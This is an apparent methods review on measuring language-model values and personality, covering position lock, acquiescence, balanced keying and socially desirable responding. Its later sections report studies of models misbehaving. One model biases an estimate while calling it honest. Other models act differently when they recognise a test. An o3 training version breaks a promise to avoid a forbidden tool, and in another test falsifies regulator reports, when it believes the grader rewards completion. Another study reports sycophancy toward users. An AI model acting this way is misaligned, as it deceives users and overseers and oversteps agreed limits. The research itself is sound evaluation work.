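A study that reports only P throws away the number that separates the first two rows.

Won and colleagues use a simpler test, which counts a dilemma as locked if the model's more frequent letter is the same under both labellings. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was locked on all 18 dilemmas and had an extremity of 0.06. Opus 4.8 was locked on 11 and scored 0.34, and Claude Sonnet 5 was locked on 9 and scored 0.48. The other six models were locked on at most four and scored between 0.77 and 0.95.

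Across the nine models, the correlation between the share of locked dilemmas and extremity was −0.986. That looks like a striking discovery, but the two measures come from the same answers, and a locked dilemma has a P near 0.5 and so adds almost nothing to extremity. If L is the share of locked dilemmas,

extremity = L × (extremity on locked dilemmas) + (1 − L) × (extremity on the others)

Because the first term is near zero, extremity must fall as L rises. Won and colleagues note this and put little weight on the correlation. Extremity on the dilemmas without a lock is more informative. It was 0.62 for Opus 4.8 and 0.87 for Sonnet 5, so these models showed moderate to strong commitment where their answers followed the content of the options.

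The lock test also gives false positives. A model that chooses between A and B at random, with equal probability, has a 41.2% chance of a majority for A in 20 answers, the same chance of a majority for B, and a 17.6% chance of a tie. The chance of a majority for the same letter under both labellings is 2 × 0.412², or about 34%, so roughly 6 of 18 dilemmas would look locked by chance. The counts for DeepSeek and Opus 4.8 are clearly higher. Sonnet 5's count of nine could be due to chance, and Won and colleagues leave its case undecided.

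### The same model through another door

Won and colleagues first questioned the Claude models through Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line coding tool, which adds its own system prompt. They then repeated the test through the raw API, the interface developers' programs use to send requests directly, once without reasoning and once with reasoning allowed. They had first questioned DeepSeek through another company's agent software, with a tight limit on output length. DeepSeek returned nothing through the raw API without reasoning, so it has no result for that condition.

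| Model | Measure | First client | Raw API | Reasoning allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Extremity | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| | Locked dilemmas | 11 | 7 | 4 |
| Sonnet 5 | Extremity | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| | Locked dilemmas | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Extremity | 0.06 | – | 0.63 |
| | Locked dilemmas | 18 | – | 4 |

An auditor who used only the first client might have called all three models neutral. For the two Claude models, changing the client caused the rise in extremity, with reasoning off before and after the change. Allowing reasoning further reduced the number of locked dilemmas but did not raise extremity.

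Models that are allowed to reason don't always do so, and researchers have to check how often they do. Even at the highest effort setting, Opus 4.8 reasoned before only 127 of its 720 answers, while Sonnet 5 reasoned before 598. When Won and colleagues later compared languages, Opus 4.8 reasoned before about a fifth of its answers in Korean and more than three quarters in English.

More reasoning does not reliably solve this problem. Won and colleagues raised the effort setting for the newer Claude Opus 5 from lowest to highest on English versions of the dilemmas. The share of answers with reasoning rose from zero to 22%, but extremity stayed between 0.93 and 0.96. At most one dilemma was locked at any setting, so there was little locking for reasoning to remove. In a separate Korean test with reasoning allowed, the same model looked locked on three of the 18 dilemmas, fewer than would be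 expected by chance from a model with no preference between the options.

The system prompt can also change the answers. When Won and colleagues added a generic prompt for an AI agent to the raw API, Opus 4.8's P moved by an average of 0.17 per dilemma and Sonnet 5's by 0.13. The prompt also ended Opus 4.8's refusals to give a single letter. Without it, the model had refused in 85 of 720 answers, sometimes on the grounds that one letter would misrepresent a judgment that depended on the situation. But the generic prompt did not reproduce the answers from Claude Code, so it remains unclear what in that tool caused the lock.

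Refusals can create a false lock. On one dilemma, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused or hedged in 26 of 40 answers, with replies such as "I cannot reduce this choice to A or B". The first version of the scoring program counted any A or B in the text as a choice, so these replies made the dilemma look locked. Won and colleagues found the error because they had saved the full replies.

Most of these problems don't undermine a result in which two models score clearly on opposite sides of 0.5 on the same dilemma. Position lock is unlikely to explain such a difference, because a fully locked model scores 0.5. These opposite choices made up 73–88% of the measured distance between xAI's Grok-3 and five of the other models, but the intervals around these figures are wide because there were only 18 dilemmas.

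### Reading a middling score

The procedure that Won and colleagues recommend, with some practical additions, is as follows.

1. Present each item equally often under both labellings, in fresh conversations, and save the full replies. Count only clear choices as answers and report refusals separately.
2. For each item, check whether the model's more frequent letter stays the same when the labels swap.
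3. Report the share of locked items next to the extremity score, together with the share expected by chance.
4. Interpret a middling score as neutrality or weak commitment only after ruling out a lock. A small sample that fails to detect one does not rule it out.
5. If many items are locked, report the extremity of the remaining items separately. They are a selected subset, so their score can't stand in for the whole set.

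To separate the effect of the label from the effect of position, a researcher can use four layouts instead of two, so that each value appears in both positions under both labels. Asking for the text of the option instead of its letter removes the label but not the effect of position. Neither method corrects for a bias towards the word "yes" or for the influence of earlier questions. The report should also name the client, system prompt, reasoning setting and language, since each can change the result.

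Counterbalancing compares answers to the same choice in different layouts, so it needs only a repeatable tendency to choose one option's content over the other's, not a fixed attitude. It also works whatever causes the position effect, whether a tired reader's haste or something a model picked up in training. If the respondent has no leaning, an even split is the correct result, provided that the chosen letters also change when the labels are swapped. If the model always chooses the same letter, the researcher learns which letter it favours but nothing about its values on that item.

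## Balancing agreement: forward and reverse-worded items

To remove acquiescence, the researcher has to reverse the statement itself, for example by asking some people whether they agree that the courts are too lenient and others whether they agree that the courts are too harsh. Changing the order of "agree" and "disagree" does not work, because someone who agrees with everything will tick "agree" wherever it appears.

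### How strongly people acquiesce

Krosnick puts the average acquiescence effect at about 10%, based on several kinds of evidence. In seven studies, an average of 22% of people agreed with both a statement and its reversal, while 10% disagreed with both. In eight others, 14% more people agreed with an assertion than chose the same view when the question offered both sides. Across more than 40 studies, the correlation between people's answers to opposite statements averaged only −0.22, though it should have been strongly negative.

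A 10-point gap between two opposite wordings can mean that each is off by only 5 points. Suppose true support for a view is s and acquiescence adds d to agreement with any statement. Then s + d agree with the assertion and s − d disagree with its opposite. Krosnick reports averages of 52% and 42%, which give an s of 47% and a d of 5 points.

An error of five points matters much more when hardly anyone holds a view than when half the public does. If 3% of people believe a conspiracy theory and another 5% agree only because of how the question is worded, most of the 8% who agree don't believe it. On unfamiliar topics, the gap between responses to the original and negated statements can also be much wider than 10 points. In a Chinese survey, the share who appeared to believe that Barack Obama was born outside the United States differed by 43 points between the two wordings. In American surveys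 of this kind, very conservative and very liberal people acquiesced more than people with weaker ideologies, so one-sided wording can also exaggerate the link between ideology and conspiracy beliefs.

Krosnick describes three explanations for acquiescence. Some people may be agreeable by temperament, some may defer to an interviewer of higher status, and some may be satisficing. Most people look first for reasons to agree, so a tired respondent may stop before reaching the reasons to disagree. The evidence fits satisficing best, since people acquiesce more under conditions that encourage it, such as hard questions. However, they don't acquiesce more on topics they care little about, although the theory predicts they would. The tendency is fairly stable over a month (a correlation of about 0.75) but much less so over four years (0.35).

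None of the three explanations carries over directly to a language model, although training on human approval might teach it something like deference.

### Reversing the statement or replacing the answer scale

The standard remedy is balanced keying, in which half of the items are forward-keyed, so agreement indicates more of the trait, and half are reverse-keyed, so agreement indicates less. *Advancing the psychometrics of reverse-keyed items* distinguishes three ways to reverse an item: describing the opposite quality, adding a negation or, rarely, reversing the answer scale. Before averaging, the researcher recodes the answers to reverse-keyed items, so a 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 becomes a 2. A habit of agreeing then raises half the scores and lowers the other half.

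Balancing forward and reverse items cancels acquiescence only in the total score. The Japanese version of the Big Five Inventory-2, a personality questionnaire, has equal numbers of both in every scale. According to *A validation of the Japanese adaptation of the Big Five Inventory-2*, the scale scores automatically control for acquiescence, but a statistical model of the individual items still had to include it as a separate factor. Balancing therefore doesn't correct the response to a single item that a researcher quotes from the questionnaire. *Acquiescence Bias and Criterion Validity* (2026) reports that acquiescence, like other response biases, also varies in size across samples and topics.

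In *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options*, Saris, Revilla and colleagues (2010) object that balancing places people who agree with everything near the middle of the scale, where there is no reason to think they belong. They recommend item-specific answer options, which name the possible answers. For example, the researcher asks people to rate their health from excellent to bad, instead of asking whether they agree that it is excellent. This also spares respondents the step of translating their answer into agreement or disagreement, which can be ambiguous. Someone who disagrees with "I am generally a happy person" may be unhappy, neither happy nor unhappy, or happy all the time.

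The European Social Survey tested both formats in 23 countries with questions about how many immigrants to admit. Saris and colleagues scored each format by multiplying its reliability by its validity, which here means freedom from effects of the format itself. The five-point agree/disagree questions scored between 0.48 and 0.51. The item-specific questions scored 0.85 to 0.89 in the main interview. The fairer comparison is with their scores of 0.76 to 0.77 in the follow-up questionnaire, where the agree/disagree version also appeared. However, *Much ado about acquiescence* (2015) argues that there is little evidence that switching to item-specific questions improves data quality.

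Item-specific options remove the word "agree" from a model's prompt too. They don't remove biases towards a particular letter or position in the list, so the researcher still has to counterbalance the options' letters and order.

### Separating the trait from the bias

Balanced items do more than cancel the bias, because they also allow the researcher to measure it. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, start from a simple model of an answer. Let θ be the respondent's trait, b the bias and m the midpoint of the scale. A trait of θ calls for the answer θ on a forward item and its mirror image, 2m − θ, on a reverse item. The bias adds b to both. If F and R are the average raw answers to the forward and reverse items, with enough items for the noise to average out, then

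F = θ + b
R = 2m − θ + b

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes the bias, and adding them removes the trait:

θ = m + (F − R)/2
b = (F + R)/2 − m

Suppose a respondent averages 4.2 on the forward items and 3.4 on the reverse items of an extraversion scale from 1 to 5, where the midpoint m is 3. The trait is 3 + 0.8/2 = 3.4, and the bias is 7.6/2 − 3 = 0.8. A questionnaire with only the forward items would give a score of 4.2, which looks extraverted, while one with only the reverse items would give 6 − 3.4 = 2.6 after recoding, which is below the midpoint and looks introverted.

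Most questionnaires fall somewhere in between. If a share q of the items is reversed, the recoded average is

score = θ + (1 − 2q)b

With one reversed item in five, the respondent in the example scores 3.4 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 3.88. The bias cancels only when half the items are reversed (q = 1/2), so a few reversed items are not enough to remove it.

These formulas assume that the bias is equally strong on both kinds of item and that the reverse items are true opposites of the forward ones. They also don't account for the ends of the scale. A respondent who already answers 5 cannot go higher, so a strong trait can hide part of the bias.

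### What the method found in 56 models

Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item personality questionnaire to 56 instruction-tuned models and compared their answers with those of 20,993 people. Forty-six of the models were open, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and ten were proprietary, including three Claude models and three versions of GPT-5.4. The researchers presented each item in a fresh conversation at temperature zero. The questionnaire measures openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, using a nearly even mix of forward and reverse items for each trait. For neuroticism, "I worry about things" is a forward item and "I keep my cool" is a reverse item.

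If respondents differ mainly in their traits, those with high forward averages should have low reverse averages. If they differ mainly in bias, both averages should rise and fall together. When trait and bias are unrelated and noise is negligible, the correlation between the two averages is

ρ = (V_b − V_θ) / (V_b + V_θ)

where V_b is the variance of the bias between respondents and V_θ that of the trait. The share of the variance that comes from bias is therefore (1 + ρ)/2.

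| | 56 models | 20,993 people |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of forward and reverse averages, across the five traits | +0.61 to +0.81 | −0.69 to −0.82 |
| Share of differences due to bias | 81–90% | 9–16% |

Five of the models gave the same number for every item. Without them, the correlations were still positive, between 0.55 and 0.74. Some models leaned towards the high end of the scale and others towards the low end, so the pattern differs from human acquiescence, which is mostly towards agreement. This also makes flattery of the user an unlikely explanation, since flattery should push most models towards agreement.

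The bias was only slightly smaller in larger open models, and its relation with size was not statistically significant for any trait. It was smaller in the proprietary models, whose median bias matched that of people on agreeableness and conscientiousness and was about twice that of people on openness and extraversion. Their forward and reverse averages still correlated positively, but less strongly, and ten models are too few for a firm estimate. The 81–90% figure therefore mostly describes open models of modest size.

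Meyer and colleagues add that even the proprietary models were more biased than the "average human", a profile they made by averaging everyone's answers. This comparison understates human bias because averaging, which they used to remove noise from individual answers, also lets one person's yea-saying cancel another's nay-saying.

### Why internal consistency can mislead

Researchers often defend a questionnaire score by showing that its items hang together: respondents who score high on one item also score high on the others. The usual summary is Cronbach's alpha. For k items whose recoded answers have an average correlation r with one another,

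alpha = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

A shared bias makes items correlate just as a shared trait does, so either can produce a high Cronbach's alpha. For example, if bias accounts for 60% of the variance of a single answer across a set of models, trait for 5% and noise for 35%, then the answers to any two forward-worded items have a correlation of 0.65. With ten such items, alpha is 0.95, above the 0.8 or so that normally counts as good, even though the models hardly differ in the trait.

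If five of the ten items are reversed, the bias pushes the answers to forward and reverse items in opposite directions after recoding. A forward and a reverse item then correlate at 0.05 − 0.60 = −0.55, while two items with the same keying still correlate at 0.65. The average correlation over all 45 pairs is about −0.02, and alpha falls from 0.95 to about −0.20, even though the respondents are the same.

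Meyer and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. They added 24 measures of risk preference, including questionnaires and choices between lotteries, for a total of 29 instruments. The share of reversed items ranged from none to half. For the models, the correlation between an instrument's share of reversed items and the average correlation among its items was −0.95. Alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96 on instruments with few or no reversed items, but consistency fell to around zero on balanced ones, with alpha as low as −0.52 on one task. For people, the corresponding correlation was −0.41, and the balanced instruments stayed consistent.

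Meyer and colleagues found this relation in all ten combinations of prompting and answer extraction they tried, with correlations from −0.83 to −0.95. A high alpha from an unbalanced questionnaire is therefore no evidence that a model has the trait the questionnaire is meant to measure.

### Whether the models have traits at all

The title of Meyer and colleagues' paper calls the profiles "largely a measurement artifact", but the variance figures describe differences between models, so they cannot establish that the models have no dispositions. If developers all trained their models to be equally kind, the models would differ very little in kindness, however strong that disposition was in each one.

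Suppose every model's agreeableness were close to 4.5 out of 5, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and bias had a standard deviation of 0.3. The variances would be 0.01 and 0.09, so bias would account for 90% of the differences between models, and the forward-reverse correlation would be +0.8. Meyer and colleagues observed these same values, yet every model in the example is strongly and reliably agreeable. The near-zero consistency on balanced instruments has the same weakness because it also depends on differences between models.

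The trait scores are a better test of Meyer and colleagues' interpretation than the variance shares. Uniformly kind and calm models would score well above 3 on agreeableness and well below 3 on neuroticism, but Meyer and colleagues report that the models clustered near the midpoint on all five traits. That counts against a strong disposition shared by the whole panel and so supports their interpretation.

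Even with balanced items, a midpoint score of 3 can come from a moderately extraverted respondent or from one that ignores the content and answers 5 to everything, since F and R are then equal. Saris and colleagues object to balancing for this reason, and the same problem arises with a model that looks neutral because it always answers B. The bias score helps tell the two respondents apart because it is 2 for the one that always answers 5 and close to 0 for the moderate one. But a respondent that always answers 3 gets a trait score of 3 and a bias score of 0, like the moderate one, and only its individual answers, which never vary, distinguish it.

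A cluster of 56 models is also weak evidence about any one of them. Take the respondent with a trait of 3.4 and a bias of 0.8, and suppose those averages come from 30 forward and 30 reverse items whose answers have a standard deviation of 1. The standard error of the trait score is then about 0.13. The bias is twice the trait's distance from the midpoint, but that distance is about three standard errors, so this model has a measurable tendency. An auditor of a single model should report its trait score with the standard error and check that different balanced halves of the questionnaire give similar scores.

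Personality items may also be poorly suited to detecting individual differences between models. Meyer and colleagues point out that statements such as "I like to go to parties" presuppose a body or a will, and a respondent with nothing to report can respond only to the format. Studies with other material have found more evidence of individual differences. *Machine individuality* (2026) used ratings of words on 14 dimensions, including morality and emotional tone. After removing what the models had in common and each model's directional bias, it attributed between 4.8% and 34.0% of the variance to particular models' reactions to particular words. These reactions formed coherent patterns across dimensions, so models do differ individually, though not necessarily in human personality traits.

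### Agreeing, saying "no" and rejecting the proposal

Balanced keying can also be applied to yes/no questions. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) asked five models questions about legal texts in English, German and Polish. The neutral version offered two options, such as "valid" or "void" for a contract clause. Other versions asked whether the clause was valid, whether the model agreed that it was valid, or whether it disagreed. In English, the models answered "no" to the yes/no version 31% to 203% more often than they chose the second option in the neutral version. Braun concluded that the models have a bias towards the word "no", whether it signals agreement or disagreement. There was no clear pattern in German or Polish.

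Braun's counts for the "disagree" question do not fit this conclusion well. In that question, "no" means that the clause is valid, which is the first option, but Braun compared the number of "no" answers with the number of times the model chose the second option in the neutral version. A fairer test compares the answers to the "agree" and "disagree" questions. A model that answers by content answers "yes" to one exactly when it answers "no" to the other, so its two percentages of "yes" add up to 100. The formula for b then gives the pull towards "yes", with 50% as the midpoint. The percentages below come from Braun's counts for 3,394 English questions.

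| Model | First option, neutral question | "Yes" to "do you agree" | "Yes" to "do you disagree" | Pull towards "yes", in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 67% | 59% | +13 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 80% | 42% | 78% | +10 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88% | 75% | 53% | +14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | 38% | 92% | +15 |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 42% | 57% | −1 |

On this calculation, four of the models lean towards "yes" and GPT-4o towards neither word. All five support the first option less in both of these versions than in the neutral one. GPT-4o's support is 42% when the question uses "agree" and 43% when it uses "disagree", against 63% in the neutral version. That option always came first in the neutral version, which may have raised its share. Braun also used only one prompt per version, and other phrasings might have given different results.

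The remaining difference between Braun's results and those of Meyer and colleagues comes largely from what each study compares. Braun looked for an average shift when the same five models moved from one format to another, on questions that have correct answers. Meyer and colleagues looked at how 56 models differ from one another when they rate statements about themselves. A bias that goes up in some models and down in others largely cancels out in Braun's average but shows clearly in Meyer and colleagues' comparison. Neither study found the general tendency to agree that survey researchers see in people.

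A model can also answer "no" because of the word itself, the word's place in the list of options, a rejection of what the question proposes, or several of these at once. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated these causes in ten recent models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, using 20 moral dilemmas. Huang asked the models whether they approved of a course of action and, separately, whether they opposed it, with "yes" listed first or second. In further questions, Huang replaced the words with A and B and varied which letter stood for which verdict. Each effect is measured on a scale from −1 to +1.

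Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a total pull of −0.91 towards "no", of which −0.70 was tied to the word and −0.21 to the position. With A and B as labels, it showed almost no preference for rejecting the proposal. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning had a total pull of only −0.08, so it would have passed a check with reversed questions. But with neutral labels it favoured the affirmative verdict by 0.42, the largest such effect of any model. Perhaps a pull towards affirming and a pull towards the word "no" cancelled out in the ordinary yes/no format. A bias score near zero on reversed questions is therefore weaker evidence of an unbiased model than it appears.

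The balanced average is more trustworthy than the bias score. A tendency to affirm favours the action when the question says "approve" and counts against it when the question says "oppose", so it cancels out in the average, as a tendency to favour a particular word does. Huang also let the models state their decisions in free text, which a second model then classified. Across dilemmas, these decisions had a median correlation of 0.87 with both the balanced yes/no answers and ratings on a graded scale.

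The biases were largest on dilemmas where the model was nearly undecided, and almost disappeared where it had a clear view. Meyer and colleagues' formulas, which use the same b for every item, are therefore a simplification. A model will also look far more biased on a questionnaire full of questions on which it has no leaning than on one where it has firm views.

### Writing the reverse items

Inserting "not" is the easiest way to reverse a statement, but also the riskiest. Saris and colleagues note that people make more mistakes when disagreeing with a negative statement than when agreeing with a positive one, and language models handle negation unreliably. A model that overlooks the "not" gives the same answer to both versions. F and R are then equal, so the formulas return a trait at the midpoint and the misreading shows up entirely as bias. The calculation cannot distinguish a model that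 agrees with everything from one that has a clear view but missed the "not". The "disagree" questions in Braun's study have the same problem.

Meyer and colleagues found that this did not explain their results, because the forward-reverse correlations changed by between −0.03 and +0.08 when they used only reverse items without a negation. They could check this because many of their reverse items describe the opposite behaviour in positive terms. When writing new items, it is likewise better to pair "I forgive people quickly" with "I hold grudges" than with "I do not forgive people quickly". Such pairs are never perfect opposites, since someone may do neither, so it helps to use several pairs for each trait and see whether they agree.

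Meyer and colleagues also suggest reversing the answer scale on half of the items while leaving the statements unchanged, a method nobody had tested at the time. This would avoid negation and reveal a tendency to choose high numbers. It could not reveal a tendency to agree, because a model that tends to choose the word "agree" would still choose it at the other end of the scale.

Like counterbalancing, balanced keying requires only a repeatable tendency to react to the content of the items, not a fixed attitude. Without that tendency, the trait score will be near the midpoint, and the researcher should also report the forward average, the reverse average and the bias to show readers why.

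### Good impressions survive balancing

A model that presents itself as kinder than it is might average 4.8 on forward items such as "I care about others" and 1.2 on reverse items such as "I ignore other people's problems". The formulas then give a trait of 4.8 and a bias of 0. To give the flattering answer, the model agrees with the forward items and disagrees with the reverse items, as a model that really is kind would.

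Meyer and colleagues acknowledge this and count socially desirable responding as part of the trait. Their 81–90% therefore covers only the tendency to choose one end of the scale or one labelled option, and the remaining 10–19% may include differences in how strongly the models favour socially desirable answers. Reversing the statements cannot separate these differences from the trait itself, because it also reverses which answer is desirable. The researcher needs options that are equally desirable, such as a pair of statements matched on that quality.

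## Measuring and reducing answers meant to look good

Balanced keying can't remove socially desirable responding, but survey researchers have other ways to detect or prevent it. To choose among them, a researcher first has to decide whether a respondent who gives a flattering answer is lying, mistaken or right.

### Deceiving others and deceiving oneself

*Two-component models of socially desirable responding* (Paulhus, 1984) distinguishes impression management, in which people deliberately present themselves as better than they know they are, from self-deception, in which they sincerely hold an inflated view of themselves. For example, a driver who hides three speeding tickets from an interviewer is managing an impression, while one with the same record who sincerely claims to be among the safest in town is self-deceived.

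Paulhus found the two tendencies by analysing which common desirability scales rose and fell together among students. In a further study, scores on the scales most closely tied to impression management rose most when people answered in public rather than anonymously, as one would expect if they were adjusting their answers to an audience. Paulhus recommended that personality researchers control for impression management but not for self-deception. A sincere overestimate of oneself is arguably part of the personality they want to measure, and *Revisiting the balanced inventory of desirable responding* (2026) describes it as closely related to narcissism.

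The distinction can apply to a language model even if the model doesn't intend to deceive. If its answers change with who seems to be asking or grading, that resembles impression management. If its answers are equally flattering for every audience but don't match what it does, that is closer to self-deception.

Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) give an example of such a mismatch in *Value Leakage*. They asked models to estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes as accurately as possible, and added that the user would donate to a good or a bad cause depending on whether the estimate exceeded a threshold. In one run, an estimate below 40 million would help the good cause. Claude Opus 4.6's estimate fell from 54 million to 48, then 41, then 36 million in the summary of its reasoning, which repeatedly described the figure as honest. A Qwen model in the same kind of task openly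 wrote that it should aim for the good cause. Asking Claude whether its estimate was unbiased would have produced a reassuring and false answer, but we can't tell from the transcript whether anything in the model represented that answer as false.

### When the flattering answer is true

A favourable self-description can be accurate. Leising, Locke and colleagues (2016) define socially desirable responding as a positive evaluation that is not justified by how the person actually is. By this definition, a kind person who claims to be kind has answered accurately, and a correction that lowers their score makes it less accurate.

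Psychologists have long used scales, often called lie scales, to catch people who fake their answers. The scales list claims that are too good to be true of most people, such as never telling a lie, so someone who makes many of them is probably exaggerating. But *Moral sensitivity in business* points out that people known for their commitment to honesty also endorse statements about avoiding lies and fraud. A researcher who removes everyone with a high score may therefore remove the most honest people in the sample.

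The objection is stronger for language models. A lie scale works only because nearly everyone has ordinary human failings, and a chatbot may lack many of them. It has never driven too fast or taken office stationery home. Developers also train assistants to be patient, polite and helpful, qualities that count as desirable on a personality questionnaire. If training has led an assistant to reply courteously to thousands of rude users, "I remain calm under pressure" is a fair description of its behaviour. Subtracting a "desirability bias" from its score would remove the effect of the training, which is often what the researcher wants to measure.

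Despite this objection, a flattering answer can be inaccurate, because a model can be courteous and still break promises when a task requires it. To call an answer inflated, a researcher needs evidence of the model's behaviour from outside the questionnaire. Without it, they can still test whether the answer changes with the audience, since a description of stable behaviour should stay the same regardless.

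### Recognising a personality test

An early experiment of this kind varied how easily a model could tell it was taking a test. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave models a 100-item questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits in batches of different sizes, starting a new conversation for each batch. A personality test is easier to recognize from twenty items than from one. GPT-4's average scores on the five-point scale changed as follows.

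| Trait | One item at a time | Twenty at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 |

Every score moved in the direction people consider desirable, by an average of 1.20 times the standard deviation among people. All the tested models shifted this way, though with ten items per batch the shift ranged from 0.18 standard deviations for Llama 2 to 1.06 for GPT-4. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify a personality survey from five random items more than 90% of the time.

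In larger batches, a model also sees more of its own earlier answers and may stay consistent with them, so batch size alone is weak evidence that recognising the test caused the shift. Salecha and colleagues found stronger evidence in a second experiment, where they told GPT-4 that it was completing a Big Five survey and gave it only one item. The scores shifted about as much as they had with five unlabelled items.

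It is less clear which set of scores is biased. When GPT-4 was given one item at a time, most of its averages were close to the midpoint of 3, possibly because it was avoiding an answer. If so, the label or the larger batch may have led it to describe the character it was trained to have. Salecha and colleagues call the shift a social desirability bias, but they did not compare either set of scores with the model's behaviour.

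Rewriting every item in reverse, with negations, cut the shift from 1.22 to 0.54 standard deviations. If the shift came only from a preference for desirable answers, it should have stayed the same size, because a model with that preference would choose the desirable answer whichever way the item was worded. Balanced questionnaires fail to remove the preference for the same reason. Part of the original shift may therefore have been a tendency to choose high numbers. The models may also have misread some of the negations, which would shrink the shift without making the answers more accurate.

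These models are now several generations old, and much of the newer evidence comes from safety tests instead of questionnaires. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes an experiment from Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers suppressed internal features that had grown stronger during alignment training, including one associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then less often mentioned being tested, and it misbehaved more. This would be expected if recognising a test improves the model's behaviour, but suppressing these features could also affect it in other ways.

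Test recognition is hard to measure. A model may say that it suspects a test, or researchers may look for signs of suspicion in its internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports a warning that internal measures can pick up the format of a prompt instead of suspicion, and that no single measure is enough. It also describes an outside evaluator who declined to judge a model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often. For a value questionnaire, a simple first step is to put the same items in a plain survey and in an ordinary request for advice, and report both results. A difference shows that the setting affects the answers, but the researcher still has to find out whether test recognition is the reason.

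### The user as interviewer

People adjust their answers to the person asking, which survey researchers call an interviewer effect. *Measuring Support for Women's Political Leadership*, a study of African surveys, cites evidence that people are more likely to voice prejudice against other ethnic groups to an interviewer of their own ethnicity. The counterpart in chatbots is sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear.

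Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, separated two things a model can learn about a user, the user's identity and the user's opinion. Identity resembles what a survey respondent infers from an interviewer's appearance, while opinion works more like a leading question. They wrote 450 short news items on contested American policies, each with evidence for both sides, and asked 13 models to comment on them. The prompt included a description of the user's political group, a first-person opinion, both or neither. Three models, two of them among the 13, then rated each comment from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

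Fu and colleagues found that all 13 models moved towards the position they associated with the user's group, even when the user had expressed no opinion. They measured the distance between each model's rightward and leftward shifts. When the models were given only the user's identity, this distance was 15.8 points for Kimi K2.5 and 4.6 for Llama 3.3 70B. When they were given only the user's opinion, Llama moved by 10.3 points, while Kimi moved 5.2 points in the opposite direction to the opinion. Models that were more sensitive to identity tended to be less sensitive to opinion (rank correlation −0.76). A test in which users only stated opinions would have missed Kimi's sensitivity to identity.

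When a prompt contained both an identity and an opinion, the average shift was between 3.8 and 7.1 points, whereas the separate shifts added up to between 6.6 and 10.5. Giving a model a political persona changed its starting position but hardly affected how far the user could move it. An auditor therefore can't remove the user's influence by assigning the model a persona.

Some of the movement may be legitimate tailoring, since the prompt told the models that they were preparing an analysis for this user. The exact sizes are also uncertain, because when people rated 100 of the comments written in response to both cues, their scores correlated at only 0.63 with the judging models' scores. Still, the identity effect had the same direction in every model.

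Pollsters can reduce interviewer effects by letting people fill in the form alone. Researchers can do much the same with a model by leaving out any description of the user and switching off memories of earlier conversations. The result describes how the model answers an anonymous user. To find out how it answers real users, researchers have to vary the user, for example by including equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning users. They also have to report the spread of answers as well as the average, because a model that agrees with everybody could look moderate on average.

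### The grader as audience

Developers train models by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. One model could learn to do what the developers intended, while another could learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will score highly. If the grader gives honest answers high scores, both models will behave honestly, and a questionnaire or behavioural test may not distinguish them.

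Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader. They made two copies of the same model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded completing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other's, the preferences were reversed. The researchers used training because a model that was only told the grader's preference in the prompt might disbelieve it or recognise a test.

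Using two opposed authorities rules out a simpler explanation. If a model learns only that the grader likes a certain behaviour, it may infer that the developers like it too and adopt it to please them. With the authorities in conflict, the model can't please both, and the measure is

grader gap = rate of a behaviour when the grader wants it and the other authority does not − rate when the preferences are reversed

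Højmark and colleagues tested versions of a model saved at different points in a training run of OpenAI's o3. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a forbidden tool, then found that it could not finish the task without it. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. A companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, reports the same pattern in a second test, where the model suffered negative consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator.

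The researchers also checked the method on three versions of another model, one trained to please the user, one the grader and one the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority each time.

The o3 versions came from a run focused on capabilities, without safety training, so the 78-point gap is not an estimate for the o3 that OpenAI released. The invented documents may also have had side effects. Both sets greatly reduced promise-breaking in the early version, perhaps because all the documents discussed honesty. Comparing the two copies removes such an effect only if it is equally strong in both.

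This experiment resembles Paulhus's comparison of anonymous and public answers, except that it changes what the audience likes instead of whether there is an audience. The late version broke promises when it believed that its grader approved, so an answer that looks good to a model's audience may look bad to the public. A researcher who defines desirability by what most people admire would miss this kind of impression management. The full method requires training the model, which many outside auditors can't do. They can describe different audiences in the prompt, but some models in the study recognised such set-ups as tests. One reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that.

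### Appeals to honesty and third-person questions

Two easier remedies from human surveys are to ask respondents to be sincere and to ask them about other people. People who hesitate to admit their own prejudice may attribute it to "most people around here", which gives the researcher some evidence of their own views.

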